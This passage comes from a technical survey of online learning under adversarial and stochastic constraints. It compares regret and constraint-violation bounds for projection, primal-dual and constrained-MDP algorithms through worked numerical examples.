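If the comparator only had to be safe on average, the term $\sum_t w_t\,\tilde g_t(x^*)$ would remain on the right-hand side. For "always act" in branch A, each of the first 500 rounds adds a positive amount to this term, and the later rounds add nothing because the algorithm replaces negative constraint values with 0. Keeping the negative values would not fix the proof, because the weights can differ from round to round, and values that cancel in a plain sum may not cancel in a weighted one.

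The guarantee is weak over short runs. In the two-branch example with 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is 78, but the violation bound is 1,259, more than any learner could incur. The learner's actual violation is also high, at close to 500. The constraint outweighs the reward only when $w_t$ exceeds about 0.83, which takes around 600 units of violation. The dangerous half of branch A ends before then, so the learner acts in almost every dangerous round. Over a million rounds, the learner starts to back off after about 36,000 units of violation, and the violation bound is about 73,000, or 0.073 per round.

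The original algorithm also requires $T$ in advance, because $\lambda$ depends on it, and its violation bound is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ even at an early round $t$. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* removes this requirement. It replaces $\lambda$ with a decreasing sequence $\lambda_t$ and multiplies the running total by $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ each round, which keeps $\Phi$ from falling. The bounds then hold at every round $t$, with $\sqrt{t}$ in place of $\sqrt{T}$ and slightly larger logarithmic factors.

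### Projecting onto the actions not yet ruled out

The logarithmic factor in the violation bound comes from the surrogate method itself, not from a loose proof. Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, prove that the 2024 algorithm can incur violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ even when the action is a single number and neither the loss nor the constraint ever changes. A learner should need only a few mistakes in such a simple problem.

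Their alternative makes direct use of the shrinking set of permitted actions. Let $S_t$ be the set of actions that satisfy every constraint seen up to round $t$. After each round, the learner takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then moves to the nearest point of $S_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S_t}\big(x_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t(x_t)\big), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{t}}.$$

The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, by much the same argument as for a fixed set. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, and an always-safe comparator lies inside every $S_t$. A comparator that was safe only on average could lie outside some $S_t$, and projecting onto those sets could move the learner farther from it.

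The violation in round $t$ is at most $G$ times the distance from $x_t$ to $S_t$, so a bound on the sum of these distances also bounds the total violation. In one dimension, each $S_t$ is an interval, and the learner's distance from the new interval is at most the amount by which the interval has just shrunk. The total shrinkage cannot exceed $D$, so the positive violation is at most $GD$, however long the game lasts. Vaze and Sinha also obtain a constant bound when the sets are spheres or boxes aligned with the axes. For other shapes their bound depends on the sequence of sets and can be large. They therefore add a rule for switching to the 2024 algorithm, which caps the violation at order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

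In the two-branch example, suppose the learner starts by acting with probability 1. It violates the constraint by 1 in the first round, then drops to probability 1/6 and never violates it again. But in branch A it keeps acting with probability 1/6 through the 500 benign rounds, because $S_t$ still excludes anything higher. It earns about 167, the same as the comparator.

### The area and perimeter argument

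In two dimensions, for example when the learner mixes three actions, the sets can shrink in more complicated ways. The adversary can cut thin pieces from different sides, and each cut adds to the learner's violation. In March 2026 Balasundaram and colleagues proved that the total distance is still at most of order $T^{1/3}$. Researchers had widely believed that no algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ could keep its violation below order $\sqrt{T}$ in two or more dimensions.

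Let $h_t$ be the distance from $x_t$ to $S_t$. Draw the line through the nearest point of $S_t$, at right angles to the direction of the move. All of $S_t$ lies on the far side of this line. Let $w$ be the length of the line's section inside the old set $S_{t-1}$. The triangle with $x_t$ as its tip and this section as its base belonged to $S_{t-1}$, and the new constraint has removed it. This has two effects:

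- The area falls by at least $\tfrac12 h_t w$.
- The perimeter falls by at least $\sqrt{h_t^2 + w^2/4} - w/2$.

If the base is narrow, the perimeter falls by nearly $h_t$. If the base is wide, the perimeter hardly changes but the area falls by more. For example, if $h_t = 0.1$ and the base is 0.02, the perimeter falls by at least 0.09 and the area by at least 0.001. If the base is 1 instead, the perimeter falls by at least 0.01 and the area by at least 0.05.

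To compare the two, multiply the area by $2/D$ so that it has the units of a length. Whatever the width of the base, the larger of the two decreases is then at least $h_t^{3/2}/\sqrt{2D}$. The starting set has a perimeter of at most $\pi D$ and an area of at most $\pi D^2/4$, so all the decreases together cannot exceed $\tfrac32\pi D$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{3/2} \;\le\; \tfrac32\sqrt2\,\pi\,D^{3/2}.$$

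Under this limit, the sum of the $h_t$ is largest when all the cuts are equal. Each cut is then of order $T^{-2/3}$, so the $T$ cuts add up to order $T^{1/3}$. With the constants included, the positive violation is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$. Over a million rounds, this bound is $400\,GD$, while the surrogate method's bound is about $61{,}000\,GD$.

The argument does not extend directly to three dimensions. Balasundaram and colleagues report that the obvious replacements, volume and surface area, give bounds worse than $\sqrt{T}$. Their two-dimensional proof ignores how successive cuts are related, so they conjectured that the method's true violation in two dimensions is constant.

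### What the later papers of 2026 settled

The same three researchers disproved that conjecture in July, in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026). They construct a game in which the step-and-project method has violation of order at least $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ in $d$ dimensions. The bound is $T^{1/4}$ in two dimensions and $T^{1/3}$ in three, and the exponent approaches 1/2 as $d$ grows.

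Their adversary works inwards through about $T^{1/d}$ concentric spheres. On each sphere it marks points, spaced so that cutting off one leaves the others in place. When the learner is at a marked point, the adversary adds a constraint that cuts off a thin cap around it, and the learner violates this constraint by an amount of order $T^{-1/d}$. The adversary then sets the losses so that gradient descent moves the learner to the next marked point, which takes about $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ rounds. The ball inside the smallest sphere stays safe throughout, so an always-safe comparator exists.

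This lower bound applies to one method only. For algorithms in general, the known lower bound on violation when regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, which does not grow with $T$. It reaches $\sqrt{T}$ only if there are about as many dimensions as rounds, although Sinha and Vaze described their 2024 rates as matching the lower bound up to a logarithm. Some other algorithm might still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with constant violation in a fixed number of dimensions.

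Dhruv Sarkar and Abhishek Sinha proved in *A geometric approach to constrained online learning* (2026) that the step-and-project method's violation is of order $\sqrt{T}$ in any fixed dimension, whatever the shape of the sets. This makes the switching rule unnecessary. The proof uses the theory of self-contracted curves. On such a curve, for any three points taken in order, the second is at least as close to the third as the first is. Repeated projection onto shrinking convex sets produces a self-contracted path, because a projection never moves the point further from anything in the smaller set. Such a path has finite length in a bounded region, so if there are no rewards to pursue, the total violation is bounded by a constant.

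The weakness of this proof is its dependence on the dimension $d$. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, put the dimension-dependent factor at order $d^{d/2}$ and reduce it to order $\sqrt{d\log(1+d)}$. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the factor falls from 100,000 to about 5.

To do this they change the algorithm. After each round, the learner computes a point $z_t$ that satisfies every constraint so far, and it plays this point in the next round. Since $g_t(z_t) \le 0$, the violation in round $t$ is at most

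$$\max\{0,\, g_t(z_{t-1})\} \;\le\; G\,\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|.$$

The learner therefore needs a sequence of safe points that does not move much, a known geometric problem called nested convex-body chasing. Vaze and Sinha had considered chasing methods but saw no use for them here, because they stay well inside the sets while the best rewards may lie at the edge. Sarkar and Chakrabartty solve this by testing each proposed point. The learner accepts the point if its total loss stays below a target. The target is the minimum, over all actions in $S_t$, of total loss plus a quadratic penalty for distance from the starting point. Otherwise, the learner jumps to the action that attains this minimum and restarts the chase there. Regret and violation are then both of order $\sqrt{T}$. The method requires exact constrained minimisation in every round, and it is not known whether less demanding computations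 would give the same dependence on dimension.

In June 2026 Yu and colleagues answered a question about stochastic constraints, for which the always-safe comparator is a weak benchmark. Suppose each request is dangerous with probability 10%, independently of the others, and acting has a constraint value of +1 on dangerous requests and −1 on the rest. The expected value is −0.8, so a comparator that has to be safe only in expectation can act every time and earn 1,000. After a single dangerous request, the always-safe comparator can act only one time in six. An algorithm designed for adversarial constraints can be run on this problem, but its guarantee is relative to the always-safe comparator. Earlier methods that competed with the stronger comparator, which is safe only in expectation, needed a safety margin or a similar assumption.

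Yu and colleagues needed neither for their rates of $\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{T}\log T$, which hold with high probability as well as in expectation. Their algorithm subtracts a correction from the running total in each round, which limits the total's growth as slack in the constraints did before. For adversarial constraints, the same approach only matches the known rates against the always-safe comparator.

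A learner can also reduce its constraint violation by accepting more regret. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) achieves violation of order $T^{1-\beta}$ with regret of order $T^{\beta}$, for any $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. With $\beta = 3/4$ and a million rounds, the violation is about 32 and the regret about 32,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the dimension $d$. The computation per round grows like $T^d$, so this is practical only when $d$ is very small.

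The table gives the main results for convex losses, leaving out constants:

| Year | Work | Regret | Violation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mahdavi and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | Fixed, known constraints |
| 2017 | Neely and Yu | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Safety margin above zero |
| 2022 | Guo and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | Costly step each round |
| 2024 | Sinha and Vaze | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ | One gradient step each round |
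| 2025 | Sinha and Vaze | $T^{\beta}$ | $T^{1-\beta}$ | Up to logarithms; cost per round of order $T^d$ |
| March 2026 | Balasundaram and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | Two dimensions |
| 2026 | Sarkar and Sinha | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Factor of order $d^{d/2}$ |
| September 2026 | Sarkar and Chakrabartty | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Factor of order $\sqrt{d\log(1+d)}$ |

### When few actions are always safe

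All these rates for changing constraints measure how closely the learner matches the always-safe comparator. They do not guarantee that the comparator gets much reward, and an adversary can easily keep its reward very low.

Suppose acting has a constraint value of +1 in one of 1,000 rounds and −1 in the others. "Always act" meets the constraint on average by a wide margin and earns 1,000. The always-safe comparator can act with probability at most $\rho/(1+\rho)$ in that one round, and the same limit applies in the other 999 because the policy is fixed. With $\rho = 0.2$ it earns 167, the same as when half the rounds are dangerous.

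| Margin of holding, ρ | Always-safe share of acting | Reward over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 167 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regret bound then guarantees almost nothing. With $\rho = 0.05$, the surrogate method's regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 68, but the comparator earns only 48, so a learner that always holds and earns 0 satisfies the bound. A longer horizon makes the regret small relative to the comparator's total reward but does not raise the comparator's reward per round. Over a million rounds with $\rho = 0.01$, the comparator earns about 9,900, and the method guarantees about 7,900 out of a possible million.

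With more actions, the adversary has to make each one unsafe in at least one round. If an assistant has ten tools, ten rounds are enough to make declining the only action that is always safe. The comparator would be stronger if a fixed policy could depend on the request, for instance by sending files only to colleagues. The adversary would then need a request on which that rule fails.

A learner may do better than its guarantee. The surrogate method does so in branch A, but it breaks the constraint hundreds of times. When dangerous rounds are rare, later bounds based on the corruption level are more informative.

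### Allowing offsets within a window

A comparator can also be allowed limited offsets between rounds. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the comparator to meet its budget over every window of $K$ consecutive rounds. This is the always-safe comparator when $K = 1$, but when $K = T$ the only window is the whole game and the impossibility result applies again. The paper proves that for any $K$ that grows more slowly than $T$, a learner can keep both its regret and its violation of the long-term budget sublinear.

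Windows help most when dangerous and benign rounds alternate quickly. If every second round in the example is dangerous, the constraint value of "always act" alternates between +1 and −1, so the policy meets the constraint over every window of two rounds. It earns 1,000, while the always-safe comparator earns 167.

Their method, cautious online Lagrangian descent, is one of those that weight the constraint by a running total of past violations. The rates for such a method depend on how much the total can change within a window. Let $Q_t$ be the running net violation, kept at 0 or above. The learner minimises $V$ times the loss plus $Q_t$ times the constraint. As in the surrogate method, the analysis leaves a term for the comparator, here $\sum_t Q_t\,g_t(x^*)$. If $Q_t$ stayed constant over a window, the window would contribute at most 0 to this sum, because the comparator meets its budget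 there. But $Q_t$ can change by about 1 per round, so each window contributes at most about $K^2/2$, and the $T/K$ windows together contribute at most about $KT/2$.

Dividing by $V$ turns this into regret. With suitable gradient steps, the bounds for a method of this kind are

$$R_T = O\!\left(\sqrt{T} + \frac{KT}{V}\right), \qquad V_T = O\!\left(\sqrt{VT}\right),$$

provided that $V$ is at least as large as both $K$ and $\sqrt{T}$. A larger $V$ reduces the regret and increases the violation. For $K = 1$ and $V = \sqrt{T}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and the net violation of order $T^{3/4}$. For $K = \sqrt{T}$, the two balance at order $T^{5/6}$ when $V = T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds with windows of 1,000, that is about 0.1 per round for each, ignoring constants. The price of a longer window is therefore a much slower approach to zero.

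In branch A of the two-branch example, windows of up to 500 rounds make no difference. Some window of that length lies entirely in the dangerous half, so the comparator is still limited to acting one time in six. For $K$ from 500 to 1,000, the worst window contains all 500 dangerous rounds and $K - 500$ benign ones. The budget requires

$$500\,(1.2p - 0.2) - (K - 500)(0.8p + 0.2) \;\le\; 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \;\le\; \frac{0.2K}{1000 - 0.8K}.$$

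| Window length K | Share of acting | Comparator's reward in branch A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 0.167 | 167 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 375 |
| 900 | 0.643 | 643 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A learner that keeps its net violation at or below 0 in branch B can earn up to 667 in branch A. In this game, it therefore falls short of the comparator only when the window is longer than about 909 rounds. A different adversary can force regret or violation with shorter windows. It plays the two-branch game within the first $K$ rounds and sets all later rewards and constraint values to 0, so later rounds cannot offset a mistake. The earlier inequality then applies with $K$ in place of $T$, and with $\rho = 0.2$ in those first rounds, $1.2R_A + V_B$ is at least $0.4K$. If $K$ is a fixed fraction of $T$, such as a tenth, regret and net violation cannot both be sublinear.

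## From 2022: guaranteeing a fraction of the best reward

If every useful action is unsafe in at least one round, the always-safe comparator earns little, and so does a learner that only matches it. In 2022 Castiglioni and colleagues returned to the impossibility proof's stronger comparator, which must be safe only on average. They guaranteed the learner a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of that comparator's reward, where $\rho$ is the safety margin.

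### Where the share comes from

Let $x^\circ$ be the policy that has the safety margin, so that $g_t(x^\circ) \le -\rho$ in every round, and let $x^*$ be the comparator. In any single round $x^*$ may be as unsafe as the scale allows, which is a constraint value of 1. Now consider a mixture $\bar{x}$ that follows $x^*$ with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and $x^\circ$ otherwise. Its expected constraint value in every round is

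$$g_t(\bar{x}) \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 \;+\; \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot(-\rho) \;=\; 0.$$

The mixture is therefore safe in every round, in expectation, even if $x^*$ is not. Its total reward is

$$\sum_t f_t(\bar{x}) \;=\; \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\sum_t f_t(x^*) + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\sum_t f_t(x^\circ) \;\ge\; \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\sum_t f_t(x^*).$$

The last step drops the safe policy's reward, so it requires rewards that are never negative. Suppose $\rho = 0.2$, acting earns 1, and declining costs 0.2 because users get annoyed. The mixture acts one time in six and earns 1/6 − (5/6 × 0.2) = 0 per round. Adding 0.2 to every reward makes them all non-negative, but the guarantee is then one sixth of 1.2, or 0.2, which is 0 after subtracting the 0.2 that was added. Adding a constant to every reward changes the value of a guaranteed fraction of the best reward, although it leaves regret unchanged.

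The derivation holds for any policy, including the best unconstrained one, because it never uses the fact that $x^*$ is safe on average. Bernasconi and colleagues use that unconstrained policy as their comparator.

There are two common ways to state such a guarantee. The $\alpha$-regret is $\alpha$ times the comparator's total reward minus the learner's, here with $\alpha = \rho/(1+\rho)$, and the aim is to keep it sublinear. The competitive ratio is the comparator's reward divided by the learner's, so the guarantee corresponds to a ratio of $1 + 1/\rho$. Leaving out the error terms:

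| Margin ρ | Guaranteed share | Competitive ratio | Guaranteed reward if the comparator earns 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 6 | 167 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 21 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 101 | 10 |

A strict rule produces a small margin. Suppose an operator tolerates one leak per 100 requests. A leak then has a constraint value of 0.99 and anything else has −0.01, so declining has a margin of 0.01 and the guaranteed share is 1%. If the operator tolerates one leak per 10,000 requests, the share is 0.01%. If the operator tolerates no leaks, declining has a constraint value of 0, so the margin and the guaranteed share are both zero.

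Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward. In one example, acting always earns 1 and has a constraint value of +1, while holding earns 0 and has a constraint value of $-\rho$. To keep its net violation sublinear, the learner can act in at most a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the rounds, whereas the unconstrained policy acts in all of them. The constraint causes this shortfall, since no policy that obeys it could earn more.

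On easier sequences, a learner can earn more than the guaranteed amount. In branch A of the two-branch example, the guarantee is 167 out of 1,000, but a learner can earn up to 667 there while keeping the net violation in branch B at or below 0.

### Putting a price on violations

The learner cannot simply play the mixture, because it doesn't know $x^*$ in advance. Castiglioni and colleagues get the same reward with a primal-dual method, in which two learning algorithms play against each other. One (the "primal" learner) picks actions, and the other (the "dual" learner) sets a price $\lambda_t$ on each unit of violation. Either can be an ordinary low-regret algorithm, such as the weighting method described earlier. With one constraint, the method works like this:

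1. The action learner picks $x_t$ and the price learner picks $\lambda_t$, between 0 and a cap of $1/\tilde\rho$. Here $\tilde\rho$ is a cautious estimate of the margin, usually half of a known lower bound on $\rho$.
2. The action learner receives the priced reward $f_t(x_t) - \lambda_t\, g_t(x_t)$.
3. The price learner receives $\lambda_t\, g_t(x_t)$, so it gains by charging a high price when the action learner is breaking the rule.
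4. If the net violation so far exceeds $(T-t)\tilde\rho$ plus an allowance $M$, the method enters its recovery phase and ignores reward until the end.

The multiplier $\lambda$ needs a cap, but the cap never has to be very high. In the dangerous half of the two-branch example, acting scores $1-\lambda$ and holding scores $0.2\lambda$, so holding is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.83. In general, when $\lambda$ is above $1/\rho$, the safe policy's margin alone adds more than 1 per round to its score, which is more than any action can earn in reward.

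The threshold in step 4 is roughly the amount of violation that safe play could still offset in the remaining rounds. If the method waited longer, too few rounds might be left to offset the violation.

The proof adds up what the two learners guarantee. Let $S$ be the last round before recovery. The action learner has low regret against every fixed policy, including the mixture, so

$$\sum_{t\le S}\big[f_t(x_t) - \lambda_t g_t(x_t)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_{t\le S}\big[f_t(\bar{x}) - \lambda_t g_t(\bar{x})\big] - \text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{t\le S} f_t(\bar{x}) - \text{error}.$$

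The second inequality holds because $g_t(\bar{x}) \le 0$ in every round, whatever the price. The price learner has low regret against always charging the cap, and the net violation was at least $(T-S)\tilde\rho$ when recovery began, so

$$\sum_{t\le S}\lambda_t g_t(x_t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\tilde\rho}\sum_{t\le S} g_t(x_t) - \text{error} \;\ge\; (T-S) - \text{error}.$$

Adding the two gives

$$\sum_{t\le S} f_t(x_t) \;\ge\; \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\sum_{t\le S} f_t(x^*) + (T-S) - \text{error}.$$

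The surplus $T-S$ offsets the comparator's reward during the recovery phase, which is at most 1 per round. If recovery never starts, then $S = T$ and the same argument works with a price of 0. The learner enters recovery with a violation of about $(T-S)\tilde\rho$ and reduces it by about $\rho$ per round, which is enough because $\tilde\rho \le \rho$. The errors in both reward and net violation are of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$, up to logarithmic factors.

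The constants are large, though. The theorem for adversarial constraints applies only if the known lower bound on the margin is at least $2T^{-1/4}$. A bound of 0.2 requires at least 10,000 rounds, and a bound of 0.01 requires at least 1.6 billion. Even with a bound of 0.2, one constraint and a 1% chance of failure, the formula for $M$ gives more than 500,000 over a million rounds, so the method guarantees little about violation at that scale.

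### When the margin is unknown

Castiglioni and colleagues' method uses a lower bound on $\rho$ to set the price cap and decide when recovery starts. With stochastic constraints, the learner can estimate this bound in the first $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, but an adversary can shrink the margin after that. In 2024, Bernasconi and colleagues removed the need for the bound and showed why just using two low-regret learners is not enough.

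The counterexample has three phases and three actions. With 900 rounds and $\rho = 0.2$, for example, holding always earns 0 and has a constraint value of −0.2. One risky action earns 1 in each of the first 300 rounds, and another earns 1 in each of the next 300. Both risky actions have a constraint value of 0 during those 600 rounds. In the last 300 rounds, both earn 0 and have a constraint value of +1.

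A learner that switches between the risky actions at the right moment earns 600 in the first two phases, while any fixed action earns at most 300. The learner can lose this lead in the last phase without incurring regret. Suppose the price is 0 for the first 600 rounds and 5 afterwards, and the learner takes a risky action in 100 of the last 300 rounds. Its total priced reward is 600 − 500 + 200 = 300, the same as holding throughout, so its regret is zero. The price learner's regret is also zero. But the net violation is 100 − 40 = 60, and this violation grows in proportion to the length of the game.

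The remedy is to use learners that are weakly adaptive, which means that they have sublinear regret over every interval of rounds as well as over the whole game. Over the last 300 rounds alone, holding is clearly the best action, and an earlier lead no longer counts. The price then needs no cap. It follows the rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\, g_t(x_t)\},$$

with a step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that with $m$ constraints the prices add up to at most $13m/\rho$, with high probability, although the algorithm never uses $\rho$. For one constraint and $\rho = 0.2$, the limit is 65.

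This also limits the net violation, because each unit of it raises the price by $\eta$. The net violation therefore cannot exceed the final price divided by $\eta$, which is of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$. The error in the reward grows to order $\sqrt{T}/\rho^2$, which matters when the margin is small.

### Best of both worlds

If the constraints are stochastic, both methods guarantee the full reward of the best policy that is safe in expectation, up to an error of order $\sqrt{T}$. The same algorithm gives the fractional guarantee if the constraints are adversarial, and one can run it without knowing in advance which case applies. Researchers call this a "best-of-both-worlds" guarantee.

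The difference comes from one term in the proof. The action learner's regret bound holds against both $x^*$ and the mixture, but comparing with $x^*$ leaves the term $\sum_t \lambda_t g_t(x^*)$. With stochastic constraints, the learner sets $\lambda_t$ before $g_t$ is drawn, and the expected value of $g_t(x^*)$ is at most 0 in every round, so the sum is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. An adversary can make the sum large by making $x^*$ unsafe when $\lambda_t$ is high and safe when it is low, so the proof has to use the mixture instead.

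In the earlier example of requests that are dangerous 10% of the time, the learner's average reward therefore tends to 1 per round, six times the always-safe comparator's average.

When both rewards and constraints are stochastic, Castiglioni and colleagues' method never enters recovery, with high probability. If the constraints are stochastic and the margin is tiny or zero, the method still has regret and net violation of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

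The guarantee changes abruptly between the two cases. Stradi and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that these algorithms may have no sublinear regret guarantee even when the constraints are only mildly adversarial. Bounds based on the corruption level are meant to close this gap.

### The related problem of budgets

Fractional guarantees had already appeared in a problem called bandits with knapsacks, in which each action uses some of a limited resource and the learner must stop when it runs out. If an adversary sets the rewards, the learner cannot know whether to use the resource now or save it.

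Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500, and each play costs 1. A play earns 0.5 in the first half and either 1 or 0 in the second. If the second half pays 1, the best fixed policy plays half the time and earns 375. If the second half pays 0, it plays every round and earns 250. A learner that spends 400 in the first half earns 300 in the first case and 200 in the second, so the best fixed policy earns 5/4 as much in both cases. Spending more or less in the first half makes the ratio worse in one of the cases. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the same ratio of 5/4 for a pair of instances.

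With more elaborate sequences, the loss is much greater. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a competitive ratio better than order $\log T$ on every instance. If the budget is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the horizon, a constant ratio of $1/\rho$ is possible. This matches the share derived above once the constraint values are rescaled so that the largest is 1. For example, with a per-round budget of 0.2, spending nothing has a constraint value of −0.2 and spending 1 has a value of 0.8. Dividing both by 0.8 gives a margin of 0.25, so the share is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

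Competitive ratios are still the usual standard for adversarial budgets. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a ratio that depends on how much of a resource a single round can use relative to that resource's per-round budget.

### Decisions with lasting consequences

So far, an action in one round has not changed what the learner can do in the next. But an assistant working through a task can't read a file that it deleted in an earlier step. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states. In each state the learner picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a constraint value to each step. The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and a policy specifies how likely each action is in each state.

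Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, gave the first best-of-both-worlds guarantee for this setting. Their algorithm needs neither the margin nor the transition probabilities in advance. The share comes from the same mixture, with the learner choosing one of the two policies at the start of each episode. An episode can now have a constraint value as high as $H$, so a weight $w$ on the best policy is safe if $wH \le (1-w)\rho$. The share is therefore

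$$\frac{\rho}{H+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the margin over a whole episode. If every step of a ten-step episode has a margin of 0.2, then $\rho = 2$ and the share is one sixth, as before. If the safe policy has slack in only one of the steps, then $\rho = 0.2$ and the share falls to about 2%.

This first algorithm needs the rewards and constraint values of every state and action after each episode. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs only those along the learner's path. It also replaces a computationally demanding optimisation in every episode with separate updates for each state. The guaranteed share of the best reward stays the same, and if the comparator has to be safe in every episode, regret and net violation are both of order $\sqrt{T}$.

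We can learn little from these results about realistic numbers of episodes. The analysis of the 2025 algorithm shows that the Lagrange multipliers stay bounded on their own when $\rho$ is at least $T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{112m}$. With one constraint ($m=1$), ten steps per episode ($H=10$) and a margin of $\rho=2$, meeting this condition takes about 61 trillion episodes.

### What still depends on the margin

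*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (September 2025) removes the margin from most of these bounds. Its algorithm drops Lagrange multipliers. Instead, it estimates the constraint value of each action in each state and plays only policies that look safe under those estimates. While net violation is low, the estimates are plain averages, with some optimism for rarely tried actions. When net violation passes a threshold of order $\sqrt{T}$, the algorithm gives recent observations more weight so that the estimates keep up with an adversary.

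With stochastic constraints, regret and violation are of order $\sqrt{T}$ even if no policy has any slack. The earlier bound was the smaller of $\sqrt{T}/\rho^2$ and $T^{3/4}$. For a million episodes and $\rho = 0.01$, ignoring other factors, the earlier bound is about 31,600 and the new one is 1,000. With adversarial constraints, the net violation is also of order $\sqrt{T}$ without slack, and the error in the reward no longer grows as $\rho$ shrinks.

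The guaranteed share still depends on $\rho$. It is $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward, or about 1% when $\rho = 0.01$ and zero when $\rho = 0$.

The definition of $\rho$ is also stricter. It is now the margin of the worst action the safe policy might take in any state it might reach, so slack in one step cannot make up for a lack of it in another. Suppose a safe policy has a margin of 0.2 in nine of ten steps and 0 in the tenth. Under the earlier definition, the margin is 1.8 and the guaranteed share of the best reward is about 15%. Under the new one, both are 0 for this policy.

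### Safe rounds can pay for unsafe ones

For adversarial constraints, the fractional guarantees above bound only net violation. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner can be unsafe in half of its episodes and still have a net violation of 0. In branch B of the two-branch example, a learner could act in the first 166 rounds, which are all dangerous, and hold for the other 834. Its net violation would be slightly below 0, but if each violation leaked a document, 166 documents would have leaked.

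A learner with full feedback can avoid this without giving up the guaranteed share. The mixture $\bar{x}$ is safe in every round, so the best always-safe policy earns at least as much as the mixture. An algorithm that competes with that policy therefore gets the share too, and several such algorithms also bound positive violation. In the two-branch example with a million rounds and $\rho = 0.2$, Sinha and Vaze's 2024 method guarantees a reward of at least about 164,000 and a positive violation of at most about 73,000.

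The disadvantage of that route is that its guarantee does not improve when the constraints turn out to be stochastic.

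## From 2024: guarantees when the constraints change only a little

The fractional guarantees drop abruptly when an adversary changes even a few rounds. A third way to avoid the impossibility result is to limit the adversary. Researchers measure how far the constraints differ from a fixed constraint and prove bounds that worsen gradually as this distance grows.

### The corruption level

The distance is the corruption level $C$. With one constraint and a finite set of actions, it is

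$$C = \min_{g}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\big|\bar g_t(a) - g(a)\big|,$$

where $\bar g_t(a)$ is the expected constraint value of action $a$ in round $t$, and $g$ is the unchanging constraint that fits best. With several constraints, $C$ is the largest of their separate values.

In the two-branch example, holding always has the same constraint value, so only acting contributes to $C$. Suppose acting has a value of +1 in 970 of the 1,000 rounds and −1 in the other 30. The closest constant value is +1, and each of the 30 rounds is 2 away from it, so $C = 60$. If acting flips in half the rounds, as in branch A, any constant value between −1 and 1 gives a total distance of 1,000. A bound of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ is then useless, because no learner could lose more than 1,000.

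$C$ is also 60 if acting is safe in 970 rounds and dangerous in 30, and here a bound based on $C$ could help a lot. "Always act" meets the constraint on average and earns 1,000, while the always-safe comparator and the fractional guarantee are both at only 167. A learner with regret of $\sqrt{T} + C$, about 92, would earn more than 900.

Random variation around a fixed average does not count towards $C$. If each request independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous, $C = 0$. If an adversary picks 100 dangerous rounds out of 1,000 in advance, $C = 200$, even though the two sequences may look alike.

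A variation on the two-branch example shows that some loss in proportion to $C$ is unavoidable. The adversary plays the two-branch game in the first $K$ rounds only, where $K$ is at most $T/2$. After that, acting earns nothing and has a constraint value of 0, while holding keeps its margin. In both branches, acting is 1 away from 0 in $K$ rounds, so $C = K$. Repeating the earlier calculation with positive violation gives

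$$(1+\rho)R_A + V_B^{+} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{2}.$$

### Learning without knowing C

In February 2026, Stradi and colleagues gave an algorithm for which, under full feedback, regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, up to logarithmic factors. The comparator only has to be safe on average, as in the impossibility proof. The rewards may change arbitrarily, and the learner does not need to know $C$, but some policy must have a safety margin in every round.

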